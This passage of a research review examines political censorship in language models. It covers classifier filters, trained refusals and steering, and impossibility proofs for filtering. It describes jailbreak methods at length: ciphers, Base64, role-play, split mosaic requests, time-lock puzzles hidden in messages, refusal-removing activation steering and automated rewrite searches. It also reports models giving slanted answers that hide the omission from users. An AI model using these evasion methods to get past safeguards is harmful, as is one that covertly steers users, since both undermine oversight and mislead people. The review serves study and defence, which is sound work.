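Chance could explain some of the differences too, because DeepSeek's output blocks often do not recur and Gazzetta reports no counts or repeated trials. Rewording a question also changes the answer, so the filter may have reacted to the model's wording in the answer.

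A stronger test would rearrange the words of a criticism into a defence, and also restate the criticism in entirely different words. If, over many repetitions, the filter blocked the restated criticism but allowed the defence, it would probably not be relying on a word list.

Gazzetta's distinction between strikes and unions fits an existing theory. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* draws on research suggesting that authoritarian censors respond to the potential for collective action, not only to criticism. But the staff who write keyword lists may have the same priorities.

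### Disguise, fiction and split requests

Classifiers can catch many encoding attacks that defeat a word list. They are language models, so they can often read misspellings and homophones, and they can recognise a forbidden subject described in words that aren't on the list. A cipher still works if the chatbot can decode it and the filter cannot.

A harmful answer can also look harmless to a filter that doesn't see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got chemical information past an earlier Anthropic filter by having the model replace sensitive names with innocent ones or write in riddles. The user's message explained the code, but the output filter did not see that message.

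Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a difficult science test, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Answers to political questions would probably suffer less, because readers can follow a clumsy account of a protest, while a chemical procedure with a wrong quantity may be useless.

Role-play changes the setting but not the forbidden content. A good classifier that blocks soup recipes can recognise one in a retired cook's recollections even if the story never uses the word "soup". In practice, many filters miss such attacks. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten filters misclassified, and most were role-play scenarios or requests presented as research.

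Two of the filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Fiction can also cause false alarms, as happened with the request to speak as Tsai Ing-wen.

Multi-turn attacks are easier to detect if the filter receives the whole conversation. When a guest asks "how much of each?", the earlier messages show that the question is about soup. Qwen3Guard receives the conversation but judges only the latest message or answer. Young tested only single messages, so his results do not measure how well filtering with the whole conversation works.

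A filter can still make errors when a request is split up. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered pieces of a question through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together. If a user instead collects the pieces in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect them.

### Anthropic's filters for weapons information

The strongest measured results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower subject than political content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. Its developers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the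 system refused 0.38% of live traffic and raised computing costs by 23%.

The 2026 successor judges the answer together with the question, which makes coded answers harder to hide. It also saves money by checking in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot already computes while writing. These numbers can reveal what a text is about even when its wording is disguised. The probe sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

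Anthropic paid testers to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
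| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, and none of the testers found a method that worked on all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of requests over a month of live traffic.

The drop in cost is clear, but the drop in successful attacks is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. If the final system were no more robust than the earlier design, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one successful attack. The systems also protected different models, and the tests did not always use the same questions. Outside this testing programme, experts have found universal jailbreaks for such classifiers with substantial effort and automated tools.

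### Why politics is harder to define

What counts as dangerous weapons information varies little between countries. A working synthesis route for a nerve agent is dangerous anywhere, and few ordinary conversations come close to one. Political rules are much broader. Chinese regulations prohibit content that "incites subversion of state power" or "endangers national security", and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that from Beijing's legal perspective these categories include discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty. People discuss subjects like this all the time, so a filter that enforces such rules has many more opportunities for false alarms.

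Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless Taiwanese prompts. At that rate, a filter would block 39,000 of every million harmless messages. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, and a filter with that rate would wrongly block at most 500 messages in a million. The two rates were measured on very different texts, so they can't be used to rank the filters, but they show how many harmless messages a filter with a broad political boundary could block.

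People also disagree about where the boundary should be. Chu and colleagues point out that a question about same-sex marriage might need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan, although people in both places speak Mandarin. A chatbot can present several views on a disputed question, but a filter usually has to allow or block a text. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, but the provider still has to choose what to do with the texts that receive it.

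What counts as politically sensitive can also change overnight. WeChat began blocking "loosen clothing" the day after the summit at which Xi misspoke. A classifier trained the week before would have had no training examples that labeled the phrase as sensitive. The provider could retrain it with new examples or add a keyword filter for the phrase.

Another option is a classifier that takes its rules as text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels content according to a policy supplied with each request, so staff can change the policy without retraining the model. It can be slower because it reasons through each case. Chu and colleagues also found that it wrongly blocked 7.0% of harmless Taiwanese prompts, the most of any filter they tested. However, they gave it Llama Guard's policy, and a policy written for Taiwan might have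 worked better.

Anthropic counted a jailbreak as successful only if testers got detailed answers to several technical questions. A political filter could pass that test and still let through one sentence confirming that soldiers killed protesters, which may be exactly what the state wants to withhold.

### What the mathematics rules out

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of an answer if the user and the model may share a code. For any forbidden text *y* and permitted text *x*, some reversible code turns *y* into *x*. A user who knows that code can turn *x* back into *y*, so every permitted text should be forbidden as well. A filter with access only to the answer, and not to the codes the user knows, must therefore block everything or nothing.

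The proof assumes that the model can apply any code correctly, but today's models make mistakes. It also allows codes that would be useless in practice. For example, a user could define "enjoy your meal" as a code for a soup recipe, but only by writing out the recipe first. To learn something new, a user needs a method that works on any text, such as a cipher. Ciphered text often looks strange, so a provider could block unreadable answers, though this would also block some legitimate uses.

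Glukhov and colleagues separately cite Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour is permitted. This matters when a user sends the model a program for decoding a request. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but predicting what a program will do is difficult on those too.

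Their third argument is that a user can get a forbidden answer by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembling them. They call these split requests mosaic prompts. Even if the service allowed only two different replies, the user could treat one as 0 and the other as 1, and ask for the answer one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 500-character answer would take 4,000 conversations, which a provider could easily notice. More practical versions require the user to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

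The result on coded answers does not cover filters that see the question and answer together, and Glukhov and colleagues did not study filters that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's later system sees the question and answer together and uses the model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and restricting access, which a provider can apply across many conversations.

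In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter with less computing power than the model it protects. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must compute *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times, and extra computers do not speed this up.

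An attacker can lock a forbidden request inside a time-lock puzzle and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one. This attack works against any input filter that is much faster than the model, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

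Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. In that case, they construct both the model and the definition of harm so that harmful answers look the same as safe ones.

These results show that filters cannot be guaranteed to work for every possible model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, and ordinary chatbots are not built to search messages for hidden puzzles. The proofs also do not establish how often a real filter would fail against real users.

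A provider can also avoid some of the assumptions. It can reserve a filter as powerful as the model for the few conversations that a check using little compute flags as suspicious, although that check may still miss a well-hidden request. Because the provider runs the model itself, it can also add a probe that uses the model's computation. The input-filter proof applies to filters without this access.

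## How training installs political refusals and scripted answers

A trained refusal is part of the model, unlike a filter, which a provider can switch off without changing the model. Training creates the refusal by altering the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which word it writes next. Developers set these numbers in several stages and can shape political answers at each one.

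### What each stage of training can do

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) lists filtering this text as one way to censor a model. If a developer removes every account of an event, the model never learns about it, so no jailbreak can extract that information, though a web search could supply it.

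Pretraining can also teach a model the state-approved account. *State media control influences large language models* reports that training datasets contain material scripted and curated by the Chinese state. After extra pretraining on such material, an open-weight model answered more positively about Chinese political institutions and leaders. Developers can collect this material from the web unintentionally. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

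The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses questions paired with sample answers. For a question *x* and a sample answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

L = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

P is the probability that the model gives to each token of the sample answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the sample answer. The restaurant could protect its soup recipe by pairing a few thousand questions about soup with polite refusals. If it paired them with a paragraph praising the chef instead, training with the same formula would teach the model narrative steering. Both versions make other words more likely after a question about soup, without deleting the recipe.

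In preference training, the model writes several answers to a question, and people or another model compare them. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers. If raters score a frank account of a protest at 0, a refusal at 0.5 and the official account at 1, the model will move toward the official account. A developer who rewards both helpfulness and political compliance may get this result without planning it, because the official account looks more helpful than a refusal.

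Most research on Chinese models starts from the finished model, so researchers have to infer what its training did.

### Detection, routing and output

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, divides the model's behaviour into three steps. Detection means that the model's internal numbers differ between a sensitive subject and other subjects. Routing is the learned link between that subject and a policy, such as refusing or reciting the official account. Output is the resulting text. In the restaurant example, the model would detect that a message concerns the soup, route it to the policy of secrecy and then write an apology.

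Frank, the chief scientist of MACE AI, tested nine open-weight models from five developers in March 2026. Human reviewers sorted the Chinese-language answers from four of the models into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
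| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Qwen and DeepSeek recited the most propaganda but never refused, so a test that counted only refusals would have shown no restriction in either model. The sample was small, with 16 questions on eight subjects, all worded as accusations or provocations. Each model gave 32 answers, half of them in a control run on the same questions.

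### Why a perfect probe score proves little

To test detection, Frank used probes, simple checks on a model's internal numbers that Anthropic's weapons filter also uses. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). Frank trained probes on 24 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang and 24 matched questions about other subjects. The probes separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models, at every layer he examined.

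Probes also separated questions about food from questions about technology with 100% accuracy, so their accuracy on political questions doesn't show that the models have a special detector for Chinese politics. When Frank labelled the political questions at random, probes still scored 100% from the third layer of Qwen3-8B onward. With 4,096 numbers to draw on and only 48 examples, a probe can find a combination that fits any labels.

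In a better test, Frank trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%, while random labels in a similar test gave about 50%. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity in general, although Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results and some subjects had only two test questions.

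Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so a high score doesn't show that a developer trained the model to censor. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also detected the subjects but refused none of the English questions and about 6% of the Chinese ones. Frank interprets this as detection without routing. He left Yi out of his main results because of problems with the data.

### Removing the political direction

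If a model uses its political signal to choose a policy, changing the signal should change the answer. Frank averaged a model's internal numbers over the sensitive questions, did the same for the matched ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of internal numbers, pointing from ordinary subjects toward sensitive ones. While the model ran, he changed its internal state using this formula:

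*h′* = *h* − α (*h* · *v̂*) *v̂*

Here *h* is the model's internal state at one layer and *v̂* is the political direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product *h* · *v̂* measures how far the state lies along that direction. The formula subtracts α times that amount along *v̂* and leaves the part of *h* perpendicular to *v̂* unchanged.

If a question puts the state 3 units along the political direction, setting α to 1 moves it to exactly 0. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At α = 8, the state ends up at 3 − 24 = −21, so the term "removal" understates how far the intervention pushes the model past neutral. At α = 20, the answers started to lose coherence.

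Frank tried this on four models and reports that three of them then gave accurate answers: GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. The change was small, because the three models had often answered accurately to begin with:

| Type of answer, three models together | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Evasive in line with Party positions | 18.8% | 12.5% |
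| Invented or confused facts | 15.6% | 12.5% |

Each column covers 32 answers, so accurate answers rose from 15 to 17. This fits the idea that the knowledge was there all along, but a difference of two answers is weak evidence.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false accounts of events. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party, with Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were garbled and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political signal is entangled with its factual knowledge, so removing the signal damages the knowledge. The strength of the intervention does not fully explain the errors, because removing a different direction, linked to refusals of dangerous requests, produced no wrong events.

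The effect of the removal also depended on which questions defined the direction. A direction drawn from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. One drawn from eight subjects reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Unrelated directions, such as formality, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The Tiananmen test included some of the questions used to choose α. Frank repeated the test with separate questions and found almost no refusals, but the model had answered all of those questions before the intervention, so the repeat could not show that the removal worked.

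Zhipu's GLM-Z1 provides simpler and better evidence that knowledge can survive political training. It answered all 32 of Frank's English questions in historical detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it had not lost the facts about Tiananmen.

### A dial for refusals

Cyberey and Evans built a more adjustable tool. They gave eight open-weight models a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions and scored how likely each model was to refuse, from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal. From the internal states behind these scores they calculated a refusal–compliance vector, a direction that points from complying toward refusing. The formula for steering is

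*h′* = *h* − proj(*h*) + λ *v*\*.

The term proj(*h*) is the part of the internal state that lies along the vector, measured from a neutral point. The researchers first subtract it, which brings every request to neutral, and then add the scaled vector *v*\*, using λ to set the strength between −1 and 1. Because every request starts from the same point, this method causes less disruption than plain subtraction to requests the model would have answered anyway.

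The same vector can remove a refusal or impose one, depending on λ. With λ at −1, Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests fell from 91% to 6%. With λ at 1, its probability of refusing ordinary harmless instructions rose from 1% to 100%. With λ at 0, the models refused about half of the harmful requests.

These tests used dangerous or offensive requests, and the result may not carry over to politics. Frank found that the direction for political sensitivity was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests in four of the five models he compared. Political directions did not transfer between models. When he applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from 5 of 48 to 4 of 48.

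Cyberey and Evans found a second form of censorship in models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which normally write out their reasoning before they answer. On sensitive subjects, these models could skip the reasoning and avoid the subject entirely, which the researchers call "thought suppression". They also found a vector for this behavior, and steering against that vector restored the reasoning and removed the censorship.

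These methods require the model's files, so a user of the public chatbot can change its internal state only through the prompt's wording.

### How a refusal starts inside Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026), Frank looked for the parts of the model that do the routing. He concentrated on attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. He used 120 pairs of questions, such as one about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall that year.

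For each pair, Frank took the beginning of the model's answer to the harmless question and measured how much less likely that text became after the sensitive question. He then swapped the activity of single heads between the two questions. If a head helps start the refusal, replacing its activity on the Tiananmen question with its activity on the Berlin Wall question should make that text more likely, and the reverse swap should make it less likely after the Berlin Wall question.

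One head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, had the strongest combined effect of the ten he tested this way. It attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions, but to punctuation on the matched questions. Heads a few layers later, which he calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal toward refusal. When he disabled the gate, the contributions of five of six later heads fell.

The gate's own effect is tiny. Swapping its activity closed 1.13% of the gap in one direction and opened 0.34% in the other. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a combined effect as large. But Frank didn't show that disabling this head changes what Qwen3-8B writes.

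Frank ran such a test on Phi-4-mini, using harmful requests instead of political ones. Human raters judged 33 answers under each condition. The unaltered model refused all 33. It still refused 32 when Frank intervened on its gate alone, but only 8 when he intervened on ten heads spread over several layers. Many components together seem to produce the refusal, with the gate serving more to trigger it than to enforce it.

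Qwen3-8B also refused questions on fewer political subjects than the word "censorship" suggests. By an automated count, it refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one of eight about the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and none on the 13 other subjects, which included Tibet, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Two human raters counted more refusals among the 120 answers, with one marking 22 and the other 44, compared with nine in the automated count.

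Frank also weakened the political signal by subtracting a fixed amount of the direction instead of an amount that depended on the question. As he increased that amount, refusals of the Tiananmen questions fell from 100% to zero. Automated judges labelled the resulting answers factual rather than invented. Nobody checked those labels by hand, but they raise doubt about the March conclusion that Qwen3-8B's facts and its political signal are hard to separate.

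### What a cipher does to the signal

Encoding attacks exploit gaps in a model's safety training, and Frank's cipher test shows what may happen inside the model during such an attack. He taught three models a substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, then sent 120 encoded political questions to Qwen3-8B and 120 encoded harmful requests to Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

In Qwen3-8B, the political signal fell by 66% at its strongest layer, to less than half the average for harmless questions. The gate's measured influence on the signal fell by 70% in that model and by about 99% in the other two. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose again in layers after the gate. The model may decode the request too late for the gate to react, or the rise may only reflect solving a cipher. Frank's measurements can't distinguish these two explanations.

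The automated count found no refusals at all under the cipher in Qwen3-8B or Phi-4-mini. Frank then copied the gate's activity from the plain version of each question into the encoded one:

| Model and questions | Refused under the cipher | Refused after restoring the gate's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, harmful requests | 0 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B, political questions | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

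The Phi-4-mini result suggests that the cipher had cut off a signal the refusal depended on, although no human checked the count. There is no such evidence for political refusals. Restoring ten heads in Qwen3-8B brought back none, even on the nine questions the model had refused in plain text. The test was weak because there were only nine refusals to recover, and Frank altered the heads only at the last position of the prompt.

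The models mostly decoded the text or discussed how to decode it, without answering the question inside, so the absence of refusals also doesn't mean that the cipher worked as a jailbreak. A user who asked for an account of 1989 would have received only the decoded question. A checker that counts every response without an apology as a success would still have given the attack a success rate of 100%.

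### From refusing to steering

Narrative steering seems to be replacing refusal in some Chinese models, and unlike a refusal, it gives the user no sign that something is missing. Frank asked four of Alibaba's Qwen models the same 16 questions in Chinese and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average steering score |
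|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

All of them scored about 1 on parallel questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University, so the steering was specific to China. The fall in the refusal rate from 25% to 0% amounts to four refusals, and the rate had risen before it fell. Steering was already heavy in 2024, so the scripted account may have been there throughout while refusals rose and then fell.

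Small samples gave Frank misleading results elsewhere in the same study. With eight questions, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects more than Western ones by 88 percentage points, but with 32 questions the difference shrank to 9 points. Automated judges also label answers as propaganda too readily. In a separate set of 96 answers, Gemini marked 43 as evasive in the Party's favour, and a human rater agreed on 14 of them.

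Larger tests from autumn 2026 support the general picture. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. The big exception was DeepSeek's latest model, which still refused political questions at a high rate.

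The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on 28 September. According to Jarvis AI's Czech summary, *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

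For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time, and the French model Mistral Small did so 92% of the time. A model can therefore lose points on this test for reasons other than Chinese regulation. Aleph Alpha graded the answers with its own system. The company sells AI to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

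Steered answers can be hard to spot. In an example from Jarvis AI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced answer to a question about censorship in the United States, then defended China's management of the internet as a means of keeping society stable. Noels and colleagues call answers "soft censorship" when they leave out or play down important facts. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency on models from ten companies, links such answers to China's policy of guiding public opinion. It found them on religion and culture as well as the well-known forbidden subjects.

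Other answers are plainly scripted. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, quotes a reply that expressed firm confidence that the Party and the government would lead the way to a solution.

### How much the context matters

When training links a subject to a policy, a model's answers can also come to depend on other features of the conversation. Ozerov found that Chinese models' political answers changed even without a jailbreak. The models took more pro-China positions in Chinese than in English. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced this lean. So did running it inside coding-agent software, which also made refusals less frequent.

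*Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, found almost the same refusals and official answers to questions in English, French and Japanese as to questions in Mandarin. But it used just over 100 prompts and tested finished chatbots, where filters and hidden instructions can add to what the model learned in training. Ozerov's larger comparison and Frank's results on GLM-Z1 are better evidence about training, but switching to English still may not help someone using a public service.

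Some of the policy may even appear in the model's reasoning. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that researchers got Qwen to reveal reasoning that included an instruction to keep answers on China "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instruction changed to "neutral and objective", as CEIAS also describes. The provider could be adding these instructions to each conversation. Qwen could also be describing a habit it learned in training, since a language model can generate a plausible rule that nobody gave it.

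Trained habits can also spread from one company's model to another's, because developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to only about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated. Aleph Alpha inferred this from the training data, and testing it would require training the model again without those examples.

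## How trained refusals hold up against encoding, role-play and multi-turn attacks

Users of a public chatbot can attack a trained refusal only through the text they send, and their chance of success depends on how far the refusal generalizes beyond its training examples.

### Why training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed the two explanations that NIST uses: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested both on leading models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, mainly with requests for help with harmful tasks.

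Attacks that exploit competing objectives use a model's training to follow instructions, and its tendency to continue text plausibly, to overcome its refusals. In one such attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful acceptance. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, then goes on to answer because refusals rarely follow an acceptance in ordinary text. The attack stopped working on GPT-4 when the researchers replaced the acceptance with a plain greeting, so the content of the opening mattered, not just the presence of an extra instruction.

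Wei and colleagues exploited mismatched generalisation by writing requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 from the web, but their safety training probably includes no examples of refusing requests written in it. Encoding the request helped the attack more than encoding the answer, and encoding both worked best.

Attacks built on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 that Wei and colleagues took or adapted from the developers' safety tests. GPT-4 and Claude had both refused the other 317 when asked plainly, so the result is close to a success rate on prompts the models would otherwise refuse. The researchers counted any reply on the right subject as a success and did not grade its accuracy.

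Those models are long out of date, and newer ones resist many of the old tricks when an attacker uses them one at a time. Combining tricks can still work. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one technique drew harmful answers from a small OpenAI model in one of seven categories, and that adding a second technique raised this to five.

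Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because competing objectives come from the aims of training, which do not change with size. A larger model also gains abilities that its safety training may not cover.

### How the gaps apply to political subjects

Role-play attacks mostly exploit competing objectives, while encoding attacks mostly exploit mismatched generalisation. Mismatched generalisation could explain why the political signal inside Qwen3-8B weakened under Frank's cipher. Multi-turn attacks may exploit both. Each message can be milder than anything the model learned to refuse, and after several candid answers, the model is most likely to give another.

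Political training differs from ordinary safety training in that many Chinese models repeat the official account where other models would refuse. An attack that forbids the model from apologizing does not work on these scripted answers, because they contain no apologies. The user has to get the model to depart from the official account instead.

Political rules are about particular countries, people and events. If a model has learned to react to those names in direct questions, its training may not cover a question that uses a new setting, task or language.

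### A model trained to resist: DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had modified with Zhejiang University, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. According to Huawei's results, which Baptista reported for Reuters, the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful requests, but 40% successful when testers disguised the requests with scenarios, role-play or encoding. Huawei put the model's overall defence at 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model.

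A defence rate of 40% means that about six in ten disguised requests got through. This is hard to see from the overall rate, which depends on the mix of plain and disguised requests. If the overall rate of 83% is a simple average over all requests, about 72% of them were plain. With equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, the overall rate would have been about 70%.

*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"), a project page from Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes how the developers trained the model. They wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, with sample reasoning and safe replies, guided by Chinese and foreign laws and by "core values". They then used supervised training and reinforcement learning, and published the resulting weights. This training changes the model itself, and the page describes no outside filter. The page also gives no defence rates, which come instead from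 a post on a Huawei WeChat account.

Huawei's rates combine politically sensitive content with toxic speech and incitement to crime, so the rate for disguised political prompts alone could be well above or below 40%. The drop is still informative, because Huawei had trained the model specifically for safety and compliance and had good reason to publish a high number.

DeepSeek saw a similar fall in its own tests of the original model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, the share of unsafe replies rose from 25.2% to 85.9% under jailbreak attacks. Those tests also covered general harms, and the figures are for the model without the separate risk-control system DeepSeek runs on its service.

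### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented city

Liu, Yu, Wu and Shi isolated political requests in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, which appeared in September 2026. They tested ten models:

- four from the United States: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash
- four from China: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6
- two small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B

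Each model received 216 political requests in English about 18 policies, such as a pension reform or new rules for labour unions. All the requests were lawful and peaceful. Some were for help organising people, for instance with a petition or a strike, and others were for help writing something alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Every request came in three versions that differed only in the names of two cities and the government.

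| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign country | Refused: fictional places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Doubao refused 61.1% of the foreign requests, while the other three Chinese models refused 11% to 13%.

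Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a user who moves a petition from Wuhan to a fictional town is much more likely to get a plan, although they did not design the experiment as a jailbreak. Most of the plan would work in Wuhan. Changing the setting does not help someone who wants censored history, because they cannot learn what happened in Beijing in 1989 from a story about a crackdown in a fictional town.

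Changing the setting also made less difference in Chinese, where the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 18 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. Chinese-language replies often gave only partial, heavily qualified help. Counting those replies along with refusals widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points.

Changing the task had an even larger effect on three of the models. Liu and colleagues showed the Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked only whether each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused to classify a political request, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests that did not involve organising people. Doubao refused 61 of 72 times when the request involved political organising in China. The subject alone therefore does not trigger a refusal in the first three models,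 which refuse only when asked to help with the request.

### Up to 64 attempts per refusal

To test robustness directly, Liu and colleagues used a separate set of 144 requests in English, Chinese and French. Whenever a model refused one, software tried to get the same help by rewriting the request. It used a fixed library of rewrites, including personas, hypothetical framings, translation and light changes to spelling, and could apply up to eight in a row.

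After each attempt, another language model scored the reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the original request. The software dropped unpromising lines of attack and favoured rewrites that had raised the score. It stopped when a reply scored 10, or after 64 attempts. The search combined encoding and role-play attacks but included no multi-turn ones, because each attempt was a single message in a new conversation.

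In English, it recovered 74.5% of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused. The table gives the conditional rate for each of the eight larger models:

| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 50.7% | 38.5% |
| Doubao | 69.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |
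| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek | 87.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |

These figures are for an attacker who keeps trying. If each of 64 independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 73% of the time. The attempts in this search were not independent, because the software learned from earlier scores, but the calculation shows that a success rate near 75% is possible even when most rewordings fail.

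The scoring model can also make mistakes. The search ends as soon as it awards a 10, so an overly lenient scoring model has up to 64 chances to pass a poor answer. The limit of 64 attempts can also make the rate too low, since a model that refused every attempt might have answered the 65th. Liu and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound on what a determined user could recover, but this holds only if the scoring model rarely scores answers too high.

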